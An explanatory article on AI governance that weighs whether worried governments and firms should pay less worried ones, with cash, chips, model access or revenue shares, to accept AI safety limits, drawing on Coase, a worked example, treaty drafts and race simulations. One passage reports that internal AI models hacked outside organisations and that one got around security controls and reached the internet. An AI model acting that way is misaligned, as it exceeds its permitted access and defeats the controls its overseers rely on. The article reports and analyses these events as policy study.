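# Paying less worried states and firms to accept AI safety limits

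## Why worried governments and firms might pay others to hold back

Paying for restraint is a proposal for governing artificial intelligence (AI). Governments or firms that consider advanced AI very dangerous (the payers) would offer something of value to governments or firms that consider it fairly safe (the payees), in return for a limit on what the payees build. The restraint could be a delay, a test, an inspection, or an agreement not to develop a capability. A side payment is anything of value that one party transfers to get another to accept a deal it would otherwise refuse. It is an in-kind payment if it takes the form of chips, access to AI models, technology or entry to a market instead of money.

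The proposal starts from the fact that a developer bears the losses from its own caution, while others get most of the benefit. If a developer postpones a large training run by six months to improve its security, it loses sales and perhaps its lead. If the delay lowers the chance of a catastrophe, everyone gains, including its rivals. Economists call such an effect on outsiders an externality. It makes even a frightened developer less careful than would be best for the world as a whole, which is why *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes worried developers as stuck in a collective action problem.

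A developer that puts the chance of catastrophe near zero sees little benefit in delay, for itself or anyone else. An appeal to the common interest therefore gives it little reason to stop, but a payment might persuade it.

### How far beliefs differ

In one of the largest surveys on the question, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is about three times the median because a minority of respondents gave much higher figures. The wording of the question made little difference. The median was 5% for most of the four versions and 10% for one, according to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the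 group behind the survey.

The 2026 study put nearly the same question to the audience of a public event at Harvard University and got a mean of 50.5% before the event began. The audience was self-selected, so the figure doesn't represent public opinion, but it does show how widely two interested groups can differ. Several well-known people have given estimates between those of the two groups. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10–25%, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has said 20%, both as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

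Discussion does not seem to close the gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's replies after each round. Its 272 experts ended up fairly close on expected harm, which most put around "substantial", but far apart on the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend) than about cybercrime, because catastrophic misalignment, unlike cybercrime, has no track record.

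But the dispute is narrower than it may sound, because a government can fully expect a bad accident and still regard extinction as a fantasy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, between May and June 2026, a panel of forecasters estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Some restraint, the part that prevents ordinary accidents, may therefore need no payment.

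Asking language models does not settle the disagreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models, asked the 2023 question, gave a median answer of 10.0%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. That range is much narrower than the human one, but the models learned from much the same human writing, so their answers are hardly independent.

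These numbers are also hard to use for pricing a deal because they estimate the total risk, while a payer buys a reduction in it. Someone who puts the risk at 50% but thinks a pause would change nothing should pay nothing for a pause. The Delphi study's questions did not cover how well remedies would work. Amodei's view of whether slowing down would help has changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could have learned little about alignment (making AI act as its makers intend) from the models of the time, but that "an extra year or two" now could greatly reduce the danger.

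### Who was worried in late 2026

Leading AI firms were worried enough to pause some training without being paid to. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked outside organisations. Both paused some training and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to back international efforts to pace automated AI development. In September, Amodei published his call for the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet.

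By 30 November Anthropic had gone further and delayed its next model's pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, until at least January. Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that no incident had prompted the decision and that both companies acknowledged a competitive disadvantage in slowing down. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research into more capable successors. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

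Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company's shares rose 15.9% that day, but this does not show that restraint is free. A broker had begun recommending the shares on the same day and the company had entered a major stock index, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* (Chinese edition). The pause was also partial, since smaller research runs continued, and Amodei expected them to make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

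The worried firms do not want to stop altogether either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Others resisted even a slowdown. In September Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own technology (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gave his reason, that competition and market forces would push firms towards safe models. It also reported the view of Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the industry its chips, that AI companies should "run as fast as they can". By late November Meta sounded more worried. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr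 Wang, warned that people could hardly stay in control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself without human guidance. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* also reports Wang's claim that Zuckerberg wanted every laboratory to spend most of its computing power on customers instead. If Wang spoke for the company, a payer that had based its price on Meta's September position would have overpaid by December.

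It is harder to tell how worried governments are. President Donald Trump was sceptical of the September calls, UA.News reported. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That argument is about a rival's behaviour and is compatible with any view of the danger. President Xi Jinping has said that AI must always remain under human control, but a social media account tied to China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks might turn into another attempt to contain the country. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, concluded that the task is to dispel that suspicion, since Beijing already takes the risks seriously. The Center for American Progress guesses that Chinese leaders fear a reckless American laboratory more than any of their own. If so, it is not obvious which of the two governments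 would pay the other to hold back.

Money would affect these refusals in very different ways. Payment can compensate a firm that expects no catastrophe but would lose sales. A government that refuses limits only because its rival will not stop needs the rival's restraint, which a payment might help to obtain. A government that suspects a trap may become more suspicious if the offer is generous.

### Coase's argument

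The economist Ronald Coase gave modern form to the idea that people who suffer from a harm might pay to end it. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he imagined a rancher whose cattle stray into a neighbour's crops. Adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 of crops a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, he weighs that $3 against what the steer earns him. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer would pay him up to $3 a year to do without the steer, and the rancher gives up that money by keeping it. The steer costs him the same under both rules, so he makes the same choice.

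The general result is now called the Coase theorem. If rights are clear, bargaining costs almost nothing, and agreements hold, the parties will reach the arrangement that is worth most to them jointly. Which party the law initially supports affects who pays whom, but not which arrangement they reach. Coase did not think these conditions were common, and much of his paper is about what happens when bargaining is expensive.

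All three conditions are doubtful for AI, starting with the one about rights. Paying a developer to hold back treats it as having the right to go ahead. Between states that is nearly true, because no higher authority can forbid a training run. Within a country, a legislature can reassign that right, for instance by making developers liable for the harm they cause, so that they pay for the risk they create.

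Bargaining is also difficult. Coase's farmer bargains with one rancher, but a worried government must bargain with several developers in several countries and cannot observe what any of them really believes. If competing firms agree among themselves to slow down, their pact may count as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News.

Enforcement may be the weakest of the three. A farmer can count a neighbour's cattle from the fence, but it is harder to check how a data centre is being used, and no court can compel a great power to keep its promise. If a payee broke its promise and caused the catastrophe the deal was meant to prevent, there might be no survivors to reclaim the money.

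Another difference, which the theorem's usual statement omits, is that the damage from AI is a probability, and the parties disagree about how high it is. The rancher and the farmer can both look at the trampled crops and agree on the damage.

### A worked example

Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm to each side. The payer believes that a pause by the payee would cut the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 6%, an expected gain of 40 units (4% of 1,000). The payee believes that the same pause would cut the probability from 1% to 0.6%, a gain of only 4 units, and it would lose 10 units of profit or advantage by pausing. Without payment, it expects to end up 6 units worse off, so it refuses.

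Any payment above 6 leaves the payee better off than carrying on, and any payment below 40 leaves the payer better off than doing nothing, so the price range runs from 6 to 40. At a price of 20, the payer counts a net gain of 20 and the payee a net gain of 14.

| | Payee forgoes 10 | Payee forgoes 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the pause, as the payer sees it | 40 | 40 |
| Gain from the pause, as the payee sees it | 4 | 4 |
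| Least the payee would accept | 6 | 56 |
| Most the payer would give | 40 | 40 |
| Price range | 6 to 40 | none |

If the pause costs the payee 60 and the payee expects to gain 4 from it, the payee will accept no less than 56. The payer will offer at most 40, so they cannot agree on a price. A deal is possible only if the pause costs the payee less than the total value the two sides each place on it, which here is 44.

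Persuading the payee can reduce the payment it requires or make payment unnecessary. If the payee came to share the payer's beliefs, it would value the pause at 40 and make the 10-unit sacrifice without payment. It would still refuse to make the 60-unit sacrifice unpaid, but the lowest payment it would accept would fall from 56 to 20, making a deal possible. Evidence that alarms the payee is therefore worth money to the payer, which is a reason to spend on research and information sharing before side payments.

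The bargain does not settle whose estimate is right. Suppose the price is again 20. If the payer's estimate is right, the pause brings the two sides a joint benefit of 80 at a cost of 10. If the payee's is right, the joint benefit is only 8 against the same cost, so the pause is a small net loss, and the payer has paid 20 for something worth 4. The payee comes out ahead in both cases, so only the payer bears the risk of having overestimated the danger. Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens will not settle the question either, because "no catastrophe" is by far the most likely outcome whether the risk is 6% or 0.6%.

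### What a payer can buy

A test is usually the cheapest thing to buy. The payee lets an outside body examine a model, for example to see how useful it would be to someone building a biological weapon, and loses some time and perhaps some reputation. An inspection goes further and covers the developer's computers, records and staff. Amodei's plan for "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with an employee's access, is a form of inspection, and Anthropic has accepted it without payment. A payee that agrees to an inspection mainly gives up secrecy, which a firm may bear more easily than a government with military projects. Tests and inspections improve safety only if somebody acts on the findings, so a payer has to settle beforehand what will follow from a bad result.

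A delay postpones the payee's plans without changing them. Anthropic's six weeks and its 14-day wait are both delays. According to UA.News, Amodei also wants the law to impose a delay of roughly 60 to 90 days before a much stronger new model may help improve its successors. The value of a delay depends on how people use the time, since six weeks in which nobody improves a safeguard only postpones the danger.

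Giving up a capability altogether is the most expensive concession to pay for. The payee loses all the profit or power the capability would have brought, and as long as it can still build the capability, the payer must keep giving it a reason not to, so the payment looks more like rent than a purchase. OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence are close to this category but don't quite fit. Lotz calls them "evolving", and a limit that rises as safety methods improve is in effect a delay of unknown length.

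### What a payment can get wrong

A payer wants to know what its money has changed. The baseline is an estimate of what the payee would have done without payment, and additionality is the part of the restraint that would not have happened without it. If a worried government had paid Anthropic in October 2026 for a six-week delay that the company was about to make anyway, additionality would have been zero. If it had paid for a ten-week delay instead, additionality would have been four weeks. The incremental cost is the extra cost the payee bears by complying, compared with the baseline. In the example, the incremental cost is 10, and the payee's lowest price is 6 only because the payee itself sees a little value in the pause. The ozone fund, which helps poorer countries give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer, bases its payments on incremental cost.

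Leakage occurs when one actor is paid to stop an activity and the activity moves to another place or actor. Researchers can change employers, and customers can switch to a rival that has signed no agreement. If leakage undid half of the risk reduction in the example, the pause would be worth 20 to the payer instead of 40. At a price of 25, the payer would lose 5 instead of gaining 15.

The prospect of payment can also change behaviour before any deal exists. It can create moral hazard, which is riskier behaviour that arises because someone else bears part of the loss. For example, a firm that expects compensation for cancelled projects has less reason to avoid projects that may need cancelling. Payment can also create an extortion incentive, which is a reason to start or threaten a harmful activity so that somebody pays to stop it. The two differ in intent, since only the extorting firm acts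 in order to be paid.

A payee might also take the money and carry on. Results-based payment, which is already used to pay countries to keep their forests standing, releases money only after someone has verified the promised result. This protects the payer against a payee that does nothing, but much less well against breakout, where a party that had agreed to hold back advances secretly or suddenly. A payee could honour eleven months of a year-long pause, collect eleven instalments, and use the twelfth month to overtake a payer that had also slowed down, with the loss of the last instalment as a very small penalty.

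## The case for paying states with chips, model access and shared revenue

Published plans for paying states seldom rely on cash alone. They mostly offer chips, access to AI models or a share of AI revenue. One reason is the risk of breakout, in which a state accepts the payment and later abandons the limits. A payer can switch off access to a model but cannot easily get money back. Some plans target the many countries without a frontier AI industry, meaning one that builds the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Others target China, which has such an industry and would give up far more by accepting a limit.

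### Countries that build no frontier AI

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposed a club of states with the United States and its democratic allies at the core. The name recalls "Atoms for Peace", Eisenhower's 1953 speech on promoting peaceful uses of nuclear technology while containing its dangers. Members would promise to regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and act together to keep non-members from building or acquiring dangerous systems. The shared benefits would be members' return for keeping the other two promises, and O'Keefe writes that sharing would "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation".

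The states that stand to gain most from frontier AI by default would be obliged to contribute. Recipients could choose among subsidised access to existing models, help adapting those models to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, support for building their own expertise, and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to lead in drawing up the list. Their needs differ, and China may offer technological aid with fewer conditions. Some developing countries also feel that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which combines nuclear inspections with technical aid, has fallen short of its promises to them.

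Members would have frontier models tested for dangerous capabilities before release. The limits would apply only to models that had such capabilities, which would need safeguards or, in bad cases, tighter restrictions. Governments would monitor the largest users of cloud computing to identify who might be training such a model. If a member neglected its duties, the club's own experts and fellow members would inspect it, and the most powerful members would pressure it to comply. If it still did not, it could be expelled and lose access to frontier AI hardware and software.

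Expulsion is a serious threat only if a state cannot buy chips elsewhere. O'Keefe estimated in 2024 that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 90% of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, made the machines needed to produce them. A coalition with that much control over supply can reward members with chips and punish them by withholding chips.

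*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). A state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Permission to import would be a side payment to a state that could not buy the chips before, but a state that could already buy them freely would see the same rule as a threat of trade exclusion.

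A country without a frontier developer gives up very little when it promises to regulate frontier developers. It has to fund a regulator and forgo the chance to attract business by having no rules. That chance matters to a country with cheap electricity and plenty of land, and O'Keefe expects some governments to be tempted to loosen their laws to draw in capital and talent. Paying these countries to regulate therefore protects against leakage, because a developer facing strict rules at home would find it harder to move a training run abroad. Modest benefits could plausibly secure this promise from most countries, which makes it the easiest part of the case for paying states. However, it does nothing to slow the countries where the dangerous models are most likely to appear first.

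### Gifts for development and payments for restraint

O'Keefe's second reason for sharing the benefits is that he considers it a moral imperative to use the gains from AI to lift the whole world economy. Most schemes for sharing AI's benefits mix the two purposes, which makes it hard to tell how much restraint they would produce.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is the fullest survey of such schemes cited here. It sorts the motives for sharing into three groups. The first is growth in poorer countries, and the second is giving those countries a say in technology they would otherwise have to accept from abroad. The third is geopolitical and includes payment for restraint. A leading AI state could make access to benefits conditional on compliance with safety protocols,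 or use it to recruit partners for enforcing export controls. It could also share benefits simply to win markets for its own companies, which would not improve safety.

There are also three ways to share. The first is to provide resources for developing AI, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. The second is to give access to finished systems, through applications, a connection to a model that stays on the owner's computers, or models that anyone can download. The third is to share money, such as company profits or tax revenue, possibly through a global fund or shares in AI companies. The natural providers would be the leading AI states, mainly the United States and China as of January 2025, and their companies. Dennis and colleagues compare options rather than draft a treaty, so negotiators would still have to settle the limit and the penalty for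 breaking it.

A transfer that would continue after the recipient broke its promise is a gift rather than a payment. By this test, the measures that Dennis and colleagues consider ready to start at once, such as funding basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development goals, are gifts. They may be excellent ones, but a payer should not count them as payment for restraint, because it would not want to stop them after a breach. For example, a donor that pays for AI tools in hospitals is unlikely to remove them because the recipient government has licensed a suspicious data centre, and the government knows this.

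Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to press weaker ones into policies against their interests. Someone who wants poorer countries to govern themselves will call such conditions coercion, while a strategist in a leading AI state may regard them as the purpose of the scheme. Keeping separate budgets for aid and bargains would at least make clear which transfers a recipient would risk by refusing a safety limit.

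Dennis and colleagues also suggest that benefit sharing may be redundant because markets will spread AI anyway. People in most countries can already use ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta's Llama models. The benefit has to be additional, because a payer cannot buy anything with a benefit the payee would have received anyway. To count as payment, model access must be cheaper, more capable or more dependable than what is on the market. Access to more capable models is probably the most attractive of these to a government, and also the most dangerous to provide.

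### Paying the rest of the world to join a halt

States that are asked to give up more need a stronger inducement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would stop the advance towards AI that far surpasses people at all mental tasks, possibly for decades. It sets its limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and training below 10²² FLOP would require neither. By the draft's estimate, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a country that joined would give up the right to train a model with more than about a quarter of that computation.

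The United States and China would lead the coalition and hold the first seats on its governing council. MIRI's researchers expect most other states to join once they understand the danger. They suggest rewarding them with security and with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and using economic sanctions if that fails.

The draft would require monitoring of AI chips to ensure they are used only for permitted work, chiefly running existing models, and it would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. Permission to hold monitored chips therefore works as a reward for joining. This is a real incentive for a country that has few chips and wants more, but an odd one for a country that already owns them, because it gets back only part of what it had, with conditions. A state that broke the rules would face sanctions and visa bans, and if it persisted, members would disrupt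 its project.

The value of third countries' restraint depends on how soon they could catch up. MIRI's researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, it would take perhaps a couple of years for somebody else to catch up. There is therefore little reason to pay anyone outside the two leading countries for a one-year delay, but a halt of ten years or more would need nearly all other countries to take part.

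The draft has less to offer China. Beijing would get an equal place at the head of the coalition, an American promise to stop, and an end to the American lead, which the draft lists among the plan's drawbacks. These are substantial gains for a government that fears losing the race. But the plan depends on both governments already being very worried. A Chinese leadership that thought AI was safe and expected to overtake the United States would have little reason to accept, and the inducements for smaller states would not change its mind.

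### What Plan A offers China

The most detailed attempt to give Beijing a reason to accept AI safety limits is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2040* presents its recommendation as a story in which the American and Chinese governments strike a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two countries first declare their computing infrastructure and suspend all new training. They later resume under a shared capability ceiling that rises for both at the same time, then pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI reaches the level of the best human experts. In the meantime, every frontier company must let everyone inspect its research, including its algorithms and training methods, but not its weights, the numbers that make up a finished model.

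This openness is the main benefit the deal offers China. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo called it a serious concession, because the United States would give up its lead in algorithms, though it would keep its lead in computing power, which the deal would lock in to some extent. Kokotajlo has no firm view on the exact terms, and expects negotiators to add and remove concessions until both sides can accept them.

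China would also get out of a race that it seems to be losing. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of Plan A, makes this point in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten and calls the deal an "enforced tie". The argument does not require Chinese leaders to believe that AI threatens human extinction. Kokotajlo thinks that almost every government outside the United States should dread an American monopoly on superintelligence, and that even a government that does not dread it should fear the war it might provoke. In the terms of the worked example, a mutual pause could be a net gain for China, because it gives up a race it expects to lose and gains a guarantee against defeat.

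That calculation changes if China catches up. The plan assumes that the United States still has a significant lead in 2029, and *A short summary of AI 2040* concludes that a treaty would be harder to reach without one. Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead suggests that China might not need to concede much for equality, or even want it. The United States also has the most to lose from equality, yet it is the one making the offer, and the scenario deals with this by assuming that its government chooses wisely. The plan anticipates strong opposition from the leading American AI companies.

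Under Plan A, third countries would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of future AI wealth. Alexander calls this offer a "nice gesture" that the plan does not strictly need, since no other country can do much with AI. But MIRI estimates that the next competitor would catch up in a couple of years, which is the safer assumption for a deal meant to last a decade. If MIRI is right, the offer is a payment for restraint, and whoever makes it should negotiate it on that basis.

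Plan A would have China build its new data centres in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia, where the rival's army could reach them. Canada and Mongolia would get payments, jobs and a share in the AI economy for accepting the danger of hosting the data centres, while the restraint would come from China and the United States.

The location of the data centres also determines what would happen after a breach. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move on the Chinese centres, China would destroy its own machines before they arrived, and the reverse would happen in Mongolia. The proposal calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction" ("compute" means computing power). It partly solves the problem of the last instalment, where a payee has little left to lose near the end of a deal, because a breach would cost both sides more each year as their economies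 came to depend on the new data centres.

Much of the computing power that Plan A allows can be taken back, but almost none of the knowledge about algorithms can, because Chinese engineers who have read how an American company trains its models will still know it. If China left after five years, it would keep five years of American research, and the United States would keep what it had learned from China.

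*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls Plan A half a deal. The plan explains in detail how to make computing visible and how to threaten to destroy it, but gives no procedure for deciding on limits. Until China knows who would set a ceiling on capability and how often it would change, it cannot work out how much it would lose by accepting one, or how much compensation to ask for. 80,000 Hours reports that the plan's authors put the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%.

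### Chips for safety

In a much smaller "chips for safety" bargain, the United States would relax some of the controls it has imposed since 2022 on sales of advanced AI chips to China. In return, China would accept safety commitments, such as testing its strongest models before release or letting outsiders inspect certain data centres. The United States could license the chips in batches and withhold the next batch if China didn't meet its commitments.

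An unusual advantage of this trade is that the US treasury pays nothing. The US government would only need to permit the sale, since Chinese companies would buy the chips at the market price and American chipmakers would make a profit. The drawback for the US is entirely strategic, because the chips would add to the risk it is worried about.

In the worked example, the payer valued a pause at 40 units because it expected the pause to cut the probability of a 1,000-unit catastrophe by four percentage points. If it pays with chip licences and thinks the extra chips raise that probability by one point, they add 10 units of expected harm, leaving a net gain of 30. If it thinks they raise the probability by four points, the payment cancels the entire benefit. This remains true if the payer fears the catastrophe more, because doubling the harm to 2,000 units doubles both the value of the pause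 and the expected harm from the chips.

This may explain why some of the most worried people dislike the idea. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, opposes making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up, arguing that authoritarian states would then set the rules for AI.

China's interest in the controls has been clear since the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. By Beijing's own account, its delegation protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI, while the American side spoke about safety and China's misuse of the technology. These positions suggest a possible trade, but neither government's public account of the meeting mentioned an offer to accept limits in return for lifting export controls.

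In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could have licences to sell their H20 and MI308 chips to China if they paid the US government 15% of the revenue, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft* from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The condition applied to the two American sellers, not to any Chinese developer. CSET argues that such arrangements weaken American leverage and make transfers of advanced technology look normal. They also create a more specific problem for advocates of trading chips for safety, because the government can no longer offer a licence in exchange for restraint once it has sold that licence for cash.

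American policy then moved further from trading chips for safety commitments. According to Fudan University, shortly before a US–China meeting in May 2026, the White House accused actors based mainly in China of copying American models on an "industrial" scale by training their own systems on those models' answers. A House of Representatives committee also advanced a bill to work with allies to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. The trade remains a proposal, and there is no evidence yet of what China would agree to in return for more chips.

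### Why advocates prefer to pay in kind

The proposals lean towards paying in AI goods, although an economist's first instinct would be to pay cash, which the recipient can spend on whatever it values most. They favour AI goods because the payer can control them better. It can ration access by the hour or by the number of requests, cut it off after a breach, and limit it to permitted uses, as in MIRI's draft, which offers infrastructure for allowed work only. Access to a model can also be cheap to provide compared with what it is worth to a country that could not have built one.

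These advantages vary a great deal from one kind of payment to another.

| Payment | What the payer can do after a breach | What the payee keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Stop later instalments | Everything already paid |
| Access to a model on the payer's computers | Cut it off at once | Work already done with it |
| Computing time in the payer's data centre | Cut it off at once | Results already obtained |
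| Chips delivered to the payee | Stop deliveries and repairs | The chips |
| Model weights or algorithms | Nothing | Everything, with the power to copy it |

O'Keefe warns of a risk with the last two rows of the table: a badly designed scheme could let a state leave the agreement and "walk away with shared assets", such as chips and model weights. Hardware built into chips might one day block forbidden uses after delivery, but he describes that as speculative. Until such hardware works, the case for paying in kind is a case for paying with access. Plan A's disclosure of algorithms and a chips-for-safety trade are both in-kind payments, but they lack much of the control that makes such payments attractive.

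A payer that can cut off access after a breach can also cut it off during a trade dispute, and the payee will discount the offer for that risk. Suppose a government values a year of access at 20 units but sees an even chance that the payer will withdraw it for an unrelated reason before it is useful. The offer is then worth 10 units to that government. That still exceeds the lowest acceptable price of 6 in the worked example, but the margin falls from 14 to 4, and the offer would not cover a sacrifice the government valued at more than 10.

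A state has more reason to doubt that promised benefits will continue if the provider may become far stronger during the deal. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* considers a bargain in which middle powers, influential countries that are not superpowers, keep supplying the United States with chips and receive access to frontier AI. They might fear that the United States would drop them once it had superintelligence and no longer needed their chips. The proposed remedy is to give them kill switches on American data centres, so that they could destroy the machines if they lost access. The United States receives chips in this bargain, not a promise to limit AI development. A state that stopped its own AI programme in return for access would face the same danger with less to bargain with.

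A share of revenue addresses a different problem, which is that nobody knows how much AI will be worth. A fixed sum that looks generous today may look far too small in ten years. Plan A describes a scenario in which the American economy grows by about 85% in a year by 2032–33, and Astral Codex Ten's case for the plan depends largely on a surplus big enough to satisfy everyone. The more growth a payee expects, the more it would expect to lose by holding back, but the more it would also value a percentage of the proceeds. A fixed payment doesn't adjust in this way.

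Plan A could also let states earn money by holding back, although it does not present this as a side payment. Countries limit their growth to one doubling a year through cap-and-trade in computing power. Under cap-and-trade, each participant gets an allowance and may sell what it does not use, so a state that held back more than the rules required could sell the remainder. The buyer would use that extra allowance, however, so the world as a whole would slow down no further than the cap requires.

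## The case for paying firms through subsidies, rewards and buyouts

A government that cannot reach a deal with another state can still pay companies subject to its own laws, and a rival company or a donor could pay them too. Firms are in some ways easier to pay than states, because their shareholders may accept money for a lost opportunity and courts can enforce contracts with them. The money would also have to cover an ordinary commercial loss, such as market share lost during a delay, a risk noted in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

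A government could cover the cost of testing with a grant or tax credit, and a donor could fund outside evaluators. To delay a release, a government could compensate the developer for lost sales or promise to buy the product in bulk once it passes the tests. To end a line of work, it could run a buyout in which developers name the price at which they would stop. A rival could offer money, customers, staff or technical help. It has the strongest commercial reason to want the other firm to slow down, which also makes such payments legally suspect.

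A developer's business customers might also have a reason to contribute. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. The supplier may spend less on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because it does not receive the full benefit. The risks covered include misuse, misinformation and toxic output, so the result supports subsidising testing but has little bearing on paying developers to halt.

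### Rewards in a simulated race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, simulated 100 teams that race in pairs for a large prize. In each round, a team can pay a small cost for safety precautions and move at speed 1, or skip them and move at a higher speed, s. If a team that skips precautions wins, it loses everything with probability p. Over time, teams tend to copy those that do better.

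When careless work is 1.5 times as fast, the risk of disaster divides the races into three zones.

| Chance that a careless winner loses everything | Best for the teams as a group | What the teams end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Skip precautions | Skip precautions |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Take precautions | Skip precautions |
| Above 0.78 | Take precautions | Take precautions |

The lower boundary is 1 − 1/s. Two careless teams reach the prize s times as fast as two careful ones but keep it only with probability 1 − p, so carelessness benefits the group as long as s(1 − p) is greater than 1. The upper boundary is 1 − 1/(3s), because a careless team can exploit a careful one, taking the whole prize instead of half and leaving the careful team with nothing. Over one race against each kind of opponent, a careless team collects 3s(1 − p) times as much as a careful team. Carelessness therefore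 spreads through the middle zone, although every team would be better off if all were careful.

Rewards and punishments in this model change a team's speed. A rewarding team is always careful and gives up some speed to help a careful opponent move faster, for instance by lending staff or sharing knowledge. A punishing team gives up speed to slow a careless opponent, for instance by reporting it to the authorities.

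Only the middle zone needs rewards or punishments, and there punishment usually works at least as well as reward. Reward does better only when it is large and the recipient gains much more than the giver loses. In one such case, the giver lost 1.5 units of speed and the recipient gained 3. By the model's formula, teams that reward others then have an advantage over careless teams when the disaster risk is above about 0.44, compared with 0.78 for ordinary careful teams. If the giver loses as much as the recipient gains, the threshold stays at 0.78 and rewarding others has no advantage over just being careful. Teams that reward others also remain rare, because careful teams that accept help and give none do even better. This is an argument for a payer outside the race, such as a government, because it does not have to win.

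When the risk is above 0.78, the teams are already careful, so a reward only makes them faster. When it is below 0.33, a reward does not stop careless work, which is a good result in the model because speed is worth the risk. Strong punishment can suppress careless work even at this low risk, so Han and colleagues consider rewards the safer choice when the level of risk is unknown.

That advice suits new medicines better than it suits catastrophic AI. In the simulation, a disaster ruins only the careless winner. An AI catastrophe would also harm people who never entered the race, so too much caution would do less harm than too little. A payer who wants a delay should also avoid rewarding firms with help that speeds up their work. Lending engineers to a careful laboratory might keep it careful, but the dangerous model would arrive sooner.

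*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people competed in a race of this kind. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead, and once both sides had chosen it, they tended to keep choosing it. The next model suggests that in many cases the money should not go to the firms at the back, although this result could be read as a reason to pay them.

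### What cheaper computing power does

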